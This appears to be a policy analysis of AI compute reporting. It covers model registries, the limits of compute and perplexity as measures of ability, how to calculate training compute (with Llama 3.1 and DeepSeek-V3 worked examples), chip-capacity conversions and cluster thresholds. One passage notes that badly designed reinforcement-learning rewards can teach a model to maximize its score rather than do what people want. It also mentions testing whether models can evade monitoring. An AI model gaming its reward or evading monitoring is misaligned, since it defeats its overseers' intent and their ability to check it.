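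Even then, there would often be an innocent explanation. A model registry covers only the chips that train and run registered models, so the missing 80,000 may be used for video recommendations or stored in a warehouse. To catch smuggling, the government would need to track individual chips from owner to owner. The international chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss as a separate policy is better suited to that. Export enforcement is therefore a weak reason to add chip counts to a model registry, but checking the capacity figure is a fairly good one.

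### Location and provider

In an emergency, an official needs to know who can switch the machines off. O'Brien and colleagues write that a compute provider can refuse to host a dangerous model, disable one that starts to spread like a computer worm, or add protection against the theft of its weights. To request any of these, the official needs the provider's name and the phone number of an engineer who will answer at night. McKernon and colleagues ask for the developer's emergency contact details but only for the provider's name. Adding an emergency contact for the provider would cost almost nothing.

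The country where the hardware is located determines whose courts and police have authority over it. The street address is less important because the provider's engineers can usually stop a job remotely. It would matter mainly if the staff were unreachable or refused to help, or if inspectors wanted to visit. The address is also the fact most useful to a saboteur, so a registry could record only the country or region and require the provider to supply the address on request.

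Neither field would show where else the model is running. A developer can move work to another data centre between registry updates, which would happen twice a year under the 2024 proposal. If the developer has published the weights, anyone may be running a copy, and no single company can withdraw the model.

### Inference capacity

Inference capacity limits how many copies of a model can run at once. If one copy needs 32 chips, a developer with 100,000 chips for inference could run about 3,000 copies, each handling many requests at the same time. An agency could use this estimate to judge how quickly a flaw might cause widespread harm, or how much a country's businesses would lose if a provider had to shut a model down.

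A company's total inference capacity is also relevant to automated research. A company that uses a large share of it to run AI systems that work on its next model may progress faster than its training runs alone would suggest. A regulator could not work out that share from the total, and would have to ask separately how much capacity the company reserves for its own research.

The 2024 proposal combines the clusters that "train and run" models into one total, which hides how much is used for each. Separate totals would only partly solve this, because developers can move the same chips between training and inference from one day to the next. Developers would have to report averages over some period, such as the previous quarter.

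### Checking an international agreement

Under an agreement between countries to limit AI training, each government would want to know how much hardware the others have, including undeclared clusters, but a model registry contains only what developers report about their models. McKernon and colleagues compare the possible role of AI registries to that of national nuclear-material registries, which support efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. Similarly, inspectors could compare the reported locations, chip counts and capacities of clusters with what they find. Knowing the training compute of individual models would help them mainly if the agreement limited the size of a training run.

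Efficient training makes such agreements harder to check. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's figures are bad news for plans that depend on monitoring large clusters. One such plan would let researchers share better algorithms openly, on the assumption that inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to use them. If a developer can build a leading model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors must also watch much smaller clusters.

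A cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in under 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% of full speed. Such a cluster has only about one two-thousandth of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate. The commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the largest could well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors who watched only large clusters might therefore still detect the strongest models, at least until other developers learned to train them with less computation.

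### Why compute is a poor guide to danger

The main objection to all of this is that compute measures effort, and developers keep getting more out of the same effort. Estimates that McKernon and colleagues cite have the compute needed for a given level of ability halving every eight to nine months. In the 27 months since they published, that would reduce it by a factor of

2^(27÷9) = 8 to 2^(27÷8) ≈ 10.

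A model that would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2024 would now need only slightly more than 10²⁵. Anthropic's proposed threshold is therefore about where the 2024 threshold would be if adjusted for this drop. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

Much of this progress comes from better training data, which no hardware field covers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025. At the same compute, the newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and the newer designs improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, so the compute needed halved about every 13 months. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of Anthropic's proposed threshold, so the exact ratio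 between the two gains may not hold for frontier models.

Model size has also become a less reliable guide to ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was very large, but many people found it disappointing when it came out in February 2025. Epoch AI's Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training to continue that trend, but OpenAI broke with it.

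Developers instead used more reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer before answering. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures of ability sped up around the time of these changes. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

A form that covers all training compute will include reinforcement learning. No training figure will include extra reasoning, because that happens after training, each time somebody uses the model. A user with a larger budget can get better work out of the same registered model by paying for more of this reasoning. Inference capacity is the closest a hardware form can come to covering it.

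### Perplexity as a yardstick

If compute is a poor measure of ability, a regulator could look for a better one. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token in a test set, the model gives a probability p to the token that really comes next. The log-perplexity, which researchers also call loss, is the average of

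−log p

over all the tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would score zero. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 means it was as unsure as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At a score of 0.76, the number falls to about 2.1.

Pachocki links these scores to what the models could do. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could reason usefully in steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and its groundbreaking mathematical results came after it moved to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. Developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass it until they reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

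Such a limit could apply soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It finds that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times faster. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate, compared with almost three years at the old one.

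OpenAI's curve got steeper, whereas scaling laws would suggest that it should flatten out with compute growing steadily. These laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that relate loss to compute, data and model size. Each further tenfold increase in compute normally gives a smaller drop in loss.

The acceleration may have a fairly ordinary explanation. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research and spare compute at once. OpenAI similarly attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and only a smaller part to AI doing the research. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could come from how OpenAI measured it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure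 of Intelligence*.

Hardware reports could help a regulator work out how much of the improvement in AI models came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models but not the compute used to train each one. With both figures, a regulator could separate the two sources of improvement. A limit on hardware would slow progress from larger runs but do much less about progress from better methods, so training compute is useful to know even if it is a poor measure of ability.

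Perplexity has serious weaknesses of its own, and Pachocki concedes several of them. Developers use different test data (OpenAI's comes from its private code), so their scores are hard to compare. The score does not correspond to any practical task. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that floor a small improvement could mean a large jump in ability. The score also leaves out what happens after pre-training.

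The last weakness is the most damaging one for a legal limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve and setting out the drawbacks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the comparison that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made between loss and an index of general ability:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
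|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gap to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also warns that companies could game a loss limit. They might put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score rather than do what people want. As Lorica notes, they could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance faster once the limit rises. Kaplan would instead combine several measures: tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside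 auditors working inside the companies.

A registry can compare developers more easily by compute than by perplexity. Two developers who both report 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP have done roughly the same amount of arithmetic if they follow the same counting rules, whereas two who both report a loss of 0.8 may have little in common. A METR employee, speaking personally in the discussion that Mowshowitz collected, still considers perplexity a better basis than compute alone for pacing AI development, because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently. That is probably right for following one company over time, but perplexity does not give a legislator a number that works for every company.

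### Choosing whom to examine

A compute threshold can be useful without measuring danger directly. O'Brien and colleagues describe compute as a stand-in for ability, which is only a stand-in for risk. They defend compute thresholds as a first screening that lets officials concentrate on the models most likely to cause trouble. Testing then shows what those models can do. On this view, GPT-4.5 does little to weaken the case for compute thresholds, because an agency that examined it would only have wasted some time on a mediocre model.

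Missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one, and the 2026 evidence raises concern about such misses. If some frontier models fall below 10²⁶ FLOP, the screening fails at its only purpose. The usual remedy is to lower the threshold, which means more forms from companies whose models turn out to be harmless. That burden is small if registering takes a few hours, but much larger if it also brings audits and annual reports.

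Another approach is to select companies by how much they spend on AI. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a case for this in 2025. A spending test can cover research, data and reinforcement learning as well as large training runs, and accountants already check company spending. A firm that makes its training ten times more efficient would still be covered if it kept its budget the same. But the test would miss a small team that builds a dangerous model cheaply, and a company's total spending provides no information about any particular model.

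The compute test and the financial tests work best as alternatives. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company counts as a large developer only if it passes a compute test as well as revenue and spending tests, so one that spent billions on models just under 10²⁶ FLOP would not have to register. If the Act instead let companies qualify through either their finances or their compute, those that qualified would report the training compute of each important model they release, including those below the threshold. Officials could then see when the threshold had gone out of date.

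## Calculating total training compute

A developer can calculate a model's training compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips that trained it and how long they ran. In principle, both methods give the same total, but for two older models whose developers published the inputs to both, the results differ by roughly 15 to 20% under ordinary assumptions. The rules on what counts as training affect the total even more, and can move a model across a legal threshold.

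The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed official instructions. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### Counting from the model

The usual formula for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

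The 6 comes from the operations a chip performs with each parameter for each token. In the forward pass through the model, the chip multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. Training then works backwards from the error in the model's prediction. The chip uses one multiplication and one addition to find how much the parameter contributed to the error, and another of each to pass the error back to the previous layer, bringing the total to six. The chip also updates the parameter, but only once per batch, and a batch can contain millions of tokens.

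Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example. Meta's Llama team reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that the model has 405 billion parameters and that its pre-training used 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is also the total that the team published.

The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. This computation grows with the length of the text as well as the number of parameters. Nvidia counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations for training Llama 3.1 405B on one sequence. The formula gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶ for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is about 8% less. Attention probably explains most of the difference.

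The Commission tries to exclude cases where attention matters by limiting the formula to "large" models, but its definition seems to contain a mistake. It calls a model large if the number of parameters is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For an input of 8,192 tokens, that is only 683 parameters, so every modern language model qualifies. The 2020 scaling-laws paper that the Commission cites compares one-twelfth of the input length with the width of the model's layers, not with the number of parameters. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, far above 683, so attention is negligible for inputs of 8,192 tokens. In the last stage of pre-training, however, the sequences had 131,072 tokens. One-twelfth of that is about 10,900, so attention was no longer negligible.

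The formula also needs a change for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters, meaning those that process a given token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the training compute was about

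6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

The Commission's formula covers dense models and correctly defines P for them as the total number of parameters. The Commission gives no version for mixture-of-experts models, so developers of those models have to use its more general rule and multiply the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. McKernon and colleagues propose that a registry collect both the total number of parameters and the average number active across a wide range of inputs. With both, an official could immediately see whether a developer had used the wrong count.

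### Counting from the hardware

The alternative is to start with the machines:

C = N × L × H × U.

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, H is the theoretical top speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation, the share of that speed the job achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

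Meta puts the training time of Llama 3.1 405B at 30.84 million H100 hours, which is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The Llama team reports utilisation of 38 to 43%, depending on the stage of pre-training. Taking 40% gives

(30.84 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

or 16% more than the total from the model's size.

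Several things could explain the gap. The attention work missing from the simpler formula could account for about half of it. Meta describes the hours as the total needed to train the model, which may include post-training, whereas its token counts cover only pre-training. The chip records also include time spent waiting or repeating lost work, which adds no training tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs, 72 from GPU memory and 35 from network switches and cables. After each one, the team had to go back to the last saved copy of the model and repeat any work done since.

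The gap is much wider for the two smaller models in the same family. The table's figure of 15 trillion tokens for each is an assumption, since Meta says only that the family used more than 15 trillion.

| Llama 3.1 model | Compute from model size | H100 hours | Compute from hardware at 40% utilisation | Utilisation that would make them agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.46 million | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 14% |
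| 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 25% |
| 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.84 million | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | 35% |

One method puts the 70-billion-parameter model well below the EU threshold, and the other puts it almost at the threshold. The difference probably arises because the 40% utilisation figure comes from the largest model. Training the smaller models may have kept the chips less busy, or their chip hours may include more work outside pre-training. Either way, an official who has only the chip hours can't safely use another model's utilisation figure, even if the same company trained both models in the same year.

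The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its worked examples. That is optimistic, since Meta's engineers reached at most 43% after careful tuning. In one example, a language model took 370,000 H100 hours to train, and the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the same hours would give about 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

The hardware method is also not fully independent of counting operations from the model. Nvidia's instructions for measuring utilisation start with the number of operations that the model's design requires for each training step, then divide by the time the step took, the number of chips and their top speed. So a developer that reports utilisation has usually already counted operations from the model, and any mistake in that count will carry over when the utilisation is multiplied by the chip hours. The chip hours provide an independent check only if the utilisation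 comes from another source, such as counters in the chips or measurements on similar jobs.

A developer that reports its total straight from chip counters could overstate it by up to a third, because the counters include repeated work that the Commission lets developers leave out. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, so a counter would record eight where the formula has six.

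### Utilisation and number format

A chip has a different top speed for each number format, so readers can interpret a utilisation figure only if they know which speed it refers to. Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic for V3 in 8 bits, so its figures illustrate this problem.

DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. If the H800's arithmetic is as fast as the H100's, the chips could in theory have performed

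(2.8 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

in that time at the 16-bit speed, and 2.0 × 10²⁵ at the 8-bit speed. The model's size implies that they actually performed about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Utilisation was therefore about 33% of the 16-bit speed or 16.5% of the 8-bit speed. Both figures describe the same work on the same chips, and each gives the right total when multiplied by its own speed.

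The estimate goes wrong when someone combines a utilisation figure for one number format with the chip's top speed for another. An official who knew only the chip hours might look up the 8-bit speed, because DeepSeek trained in 8 bits, and assume the Commission's 50% utilisation. The result would be just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and three times the estimate based on the model's size.

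The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its number format, so nobody has to decide whether an 8-bit operation is worth half a 16-bit one. But its hardware method uses "peak theoretical performance" without specifying a format, so a developer could combine the peak speed for one format with a utilisation figure measured against another. A registry could prevent this error by asking for the peak speed the developer used, its number format, and the utilisation measured against that speed.

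### How much error to allow

McKernon and colleagues want the reported figure to be within 10% of an independent assessment. The Commission allows an overall error of up to 30% of the reported estimate and lets developers use their "best judgement" to decide whether the estimate is that accurate.

Llama 3.1 405B would meet the Commission's standard but could fail the stricter one. If Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ and an assessor calculated 4.4 × 10²⁵ from the chip hours, the report would be about 14% too low, even though Meta had used the standard formula correctly. For DeepSeek-V3, an assessor who used the 16-bit speed and 40% utilisation would get 4.0 × 10²⁴, and the company's figure would be about 18% lower. Unless the registry tells both sides which method to use, a 10% margin is unrealistic and will mostly catch differences in method.

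A 30% margin makes it hard to tell whether a model near a threshold has crossed it. A developer that reports 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 10²⁵, while one that reports 1.4 × 10²⁵ may have used slightly less than 10²⁵. Many developers may fall in that range. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the EU threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

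The Commission has reason to be lenient because it expects developers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run, when they have reserved the chips but cannot know how often the machines will fail. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute during training and afterwards. A notification must give the figure to two significant digits and describe how the developer estimated it. Two digits are more precise than the margin supports, so the description is probably more useful than the figure. A registry that collects figures only after training could reasonably set a tighter margin.

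Sastry and colleagues' claim that computational power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified" is fair for the number of chips in a building, but the total compute used in one training run is harder to determine.

### Deciding what counts as training

Two developers can apply the same formula correctly and report different totals because they count different work. For example, Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP could mean different things depending on what work was counted.

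McKernon and colleagues would count the initial training and any retraining, fine-tuning or other post-training of a deployed model. When the Commission assesses whether a model poses systemic risk, it goes further and generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including some that never changed a parameter. For other purposes it counts only compute that contributed directly to changing the parameters, so one model can have two correct totals under the Commission's guidelines.

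Pre-training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 12 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Each of the following choices could put the model above it.

**Failed runs.** Suppose the developer abandoned an earlier attempt after 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and started again from scratch. Including the failed attempt would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. The Commission does not mention failed training runs, but it excludes work that contributed only lessons, such as exploratory research. An abandoned run seems to fit that description. If the developer instead continued from a saved copy of the failed model, the work up to that copy should count, because the finished model contains it. Chip hours will include all of these attempts unless someone subtracts them.

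**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train on text that another model wrote. Generating it needs only the forward pass, so it takes two operations per parameter per token. If a model of the same size wrote 20 trillion tokens and the developer kept the best 2 trillion as part of the training data, writing them took

2 × (100 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Commission counts all the generated text, including the text the developer rejected, because the developer had to generate all of it to find the best part. The total is again 1.1 × 10²⁵. Counting only the text the developer kept would give 7.6 × 10²⁴.

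Compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if the data is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. This leaves a small loophole, since a company just above the threshold could publish its synthetic data and subtract the compute used to generate it. Few companies are likely to try this, because it would also give the data to their rivals.

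**Reinforcement learning.** Rollouts are the answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning. Suppose the example model wrote 12 trillion tokens of rollouts and the developer used 2 trillion of those tokens to adjust the parameters. Writing the rollouts took 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and adjusting the parameters took 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Including the compute for writing rollouts raises the total from 8.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

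The guidelines do not name rollouts either. The best reading is that they count, because they closely resemble private synthetic data and contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission excludes the training of separate reward models, which score the answers. As reinforcement learning grows, the failure to mention rollouts is the omission most worth fixing, and a registry could fix it with one sentence. The hardware method is also less reliable for rollouts, because chips usually achieve much lower utilisation when they generate text one token at a time than in pre-training. Applying the pre-training utilisation figure to all the hours would therefore overstate the total.

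In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, its parent. The Commission does not count the parent's training compute toward the smaller model's total. The Llama team used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve its smaller models in post-training. If the parent's compute counted, the 70-billion-parameter model would total about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 6.3 × 10²⁴.

One argument for the exclusion is that, without it, a tiny model that learned from a large one would be subject to the same duties as the large one. But the exclusion also means that a model with a low total may have acquired much of its ability from a parent model that took far more compute to train. A registry could leave the total unchanged and ask for the parent's name. Text that the parent generates for the smaller model should still count as synthetic data if it stays private.

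**Merged models.** Developers sometimes combine several models by averaging their parameters. The Commission counts the training of all of them but doesn't specify how to count training they share. Suppose a developer trained two versions of the example model for another 10²⁴ FLOP each, then merged them. Counting the shared pre-training once gives 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and counting it twice gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It should surely be counted once, since the chips did the work only once, but a form should make that explicit.

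When a developer starts from an existing model's parameters, the Commission also counts the compute used to train that model. This earlier compute mostly stays out of the total if the new model instead learns by imitating the existing one, which is called distillation. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold would therefore have some reason to prefer distillation.

When a developer continues to train its own model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to its total, even after release. A different company that fine-tunes the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can neither find nor estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

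Publishing a model's training compute can therefore change how much additional training other companies can do on it before the duties apply. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's total is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company that knew the total could do nearly four times as much additional training as one that did not.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the EU threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, but the first company stayed below the threshold and the second added less than a third of the original compute, so apparently neither would have to notify the Commission. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the one-third mark for now. It also calls the rule only indicative, so it could still act if the extra training changed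 the model significantly. A registry could close the gap by asking anyone who modifies a model to add the original compute to their own.

### What each method reveals

Readers learn fairly little from a total alone. A total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could come from training a 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, or a 200-billion-parameter model on about 32 trillion tokens. Readers learn much more from the inputs to the calculation, which differ between the two methods.

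The inputs to the model-based method are details of the product that rivals can use. A rival that knows the number of active parameters can estimate roughly what the model costs to run. If it also knows the number of training tokens, it can see how the developer divided its training compute between a bigger model and more data. This split can differ greatly between models. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, and DeepSeek-V3 on 400 per active parameter.

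The inputs to the hardware method reveal information about the company. Chip hours multiplied by a rental price give an approximate cost, and utilisation shows how well the engineers keep the chips busy. If the registry lists the number of chips and the duration separately, readers also learn the size of the cluster. Llama 3.1 405B's 30.84 million chip hours would take about 78 days on 16,384 chips.

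For a developer that keeps its model's design secret, the model-based method reveals more than the hardware method. With the hardware method, the developer can also disclose less by reporting only total chip hours, without saying how many chips it used or for how long. The same total could come from 16,384 chips running for 78 days or twice as many running for 39, but an official can still compare it with a cloud provider's bills. The model-based method has no equivalent option, because parameters multiplied by tokens is just total compute divided by six and adds no information.

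A registry like the one McKernon and colleagues propose would already hold a model's parameter count and the amount of training data, so the model-based method would require nothing more from developers. Chip hours would be an additional disclosure. A developer that submits both sets of inputs also reveals its average utilisation, even if it leaves that field blank, because an official can divide one total by the other.

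## Stating chip types, chip numbers and cluster capacity

A cluster's compute capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of one chip. The result means little without the chip type, the number format and some indication of which chips belong to the cluster. Depending on the chip and the format, the 10²⁰ FLOP/s threshold in the 2023 executive order could correspond to 101,000 chips or to fewer than 3,000.

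### From chips to capacity

Suppose a developer has 20,000 Nvidia H100s and 5,000 of Nvidia's current Rubin GPUs. With 8-bit numbers, the H100s can reach

20,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s,

and the Rubins can reach

5,000 × 1.75 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s,

for a total of about 1.3 × 10²⁰. If a form asked only for the number of chips, this developer would enter 25,000. A rival with 25,000 H100s would enter the same number and have about 40% of the capacity.

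Electricity figures are not a good substitute for chip types either. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle data centre has 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment and Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, only 824. Yet Abilene has about 25% more computing power.

The chip's maker is the best source for its speed, but footnotes can change what a figure means. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, with an asterisk that means "with sparsity". The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of the university's machines, explains that the ordinary speed is half that. Halving doesn't always work, though. Nvidia lists the Rubin at 50 quadrillion operations per second for 4-bit inference with sparsity and 35 quadrillion for 4-bit training without it.

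Even an "8-bit" speed can be ambiguous, because it may be for integers or floating-point numbers. Google's TPU v5p handles 8-bit integers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists no gain for 8-bit floating-point numbers on the v5p. A form should therefore ask for the floating-point speed without sparsity, or at least which speed the developer used.

### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

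Epoch AI compares clusters built from different chips by converting their capacity into H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's 8-bit speed without sparsity by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's Ironwood chip, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million Ironwoods count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP). It is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, using whichever format gives the highest score. For the H100,

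1,979 × 8 ≈ 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

Both formats give the same score, which AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* uses to define one H100-equivalent. Under the October 2023 export rules, a score of 4,800 was enough to make a data-centre chip subject to export controls.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second at 8 bits | H100-equivalents | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 15,800 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,500 | 8.8 | 140,000 |
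| Google Ironwood | 4,614 | 2.3 | 36,900 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 8,000 |

The speed in the Huawei row is the one the company announced for the Ascend 950 in September 2025. An announcement is weaker evidence than a data sheet, so a regulator should ask for the data sheet before relying on it.

Both measures favor chips designed mainly for low-precision arithmetic. A Rubin equals 8.8 H100s at 8 bits but only four at 16 bits, so the conversion more than doubles the apparent capacity of Rubins for a developer that still trains in 16 bits. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI defends the 8-bit convention by saying that, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. That seems reasonable for a public estimate, but Epoch AI also warns that H100-equivalents don't fully capture how useful a chip is in practice, which depends on the workload.

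The easiest mistake to make when converting chips to H100-equivalents is comparing speeds in different number formats. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the top speed of Google's TPU 8t only for 4-bit numbers, at 12.6 quadrillion operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's 8-bit speed gives 6.4 H100-equivalents, but the correct figure is about 3.2, because the 4-bit format doubles the TPU's speed.

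A registry can avoid most of these problems by collecting the type and number of chips and letting officials convert them to H100-equivalents. Officials can then recalculate every entry if the conversion convention changes, which they couldn't do if the registry held only the total.

### What 10²⁰ operations per second means

With 16-bit numbers, the threshold in the 2023 order corresponds to

10²⁰ ÷ (9.895 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 101,000 H100s.

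With 8-bit numbers it is half that, about 50,500. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold performs 10²⁶ operations in

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 29 days.

The order referred to a "theoretical maximum" capacity without naming a number format. This most naturally means capacity in the fastest format the chip supports, and chips have gained faster formats since 2023.

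| Chip | Needed at 16 bits | Needed at 8 bits | Needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | No 4-bit speed listed |
| Google Ironwood | 43,300 | 21,700 | No 4-bit speed listed |
| Nvidia Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |

Nvidia sells Rubins in racks of 72, so 2,900 would fill about 40 racks. Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubins, which means this cluster would need only about 7 megawatts. The 2023 drafters were presumably thinking of something much larger. Anyone who reuses their number should specify a format, such as 8-bit floating point without sparsity.

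A threshold could also be set relative to the largest known cluster. For systems built from 2017 to 2024, Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) includes a cluster if it has at least 1% of the capacity of the largest one known when it started operating. Measured against Colossus 2, that rule would now set the threshold at about 15,000 H100-equivalents. The regulator would need to publish the current figure, since companies can't be expected to know how large everyone else's clusters are.

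### Where a cluster ends

A single group of 9,600 TPU 8t chips is above the threshold at 4 bits and below it at 8 bits. Two groups are above it in either format if they count as one cluster. American proposals have tried to settle such cases with a minimum network speed of 100 gigabits per second in the 2023 order and 300 in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal.

A drafter also has to say whether to measure speed per chip or per machine. Google Cloud lists 9,600 gigabits per second for each Ironwood chip's links within its group of 9,216 chips, but exactly 100 for the chip's connection to the wider data-centre network. "Faster than 100" therefore excludes the wider network if officials measure per chip. Each machine holds four chips, so if they measure per machine, the network runs at 400 gigabits per second and passes both tests.

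One group of Ironwoods has a capacity of about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s at 8 bits. If a company had three groups in one building, the same equipment could count as one reportable cluster or three unreportable ones.

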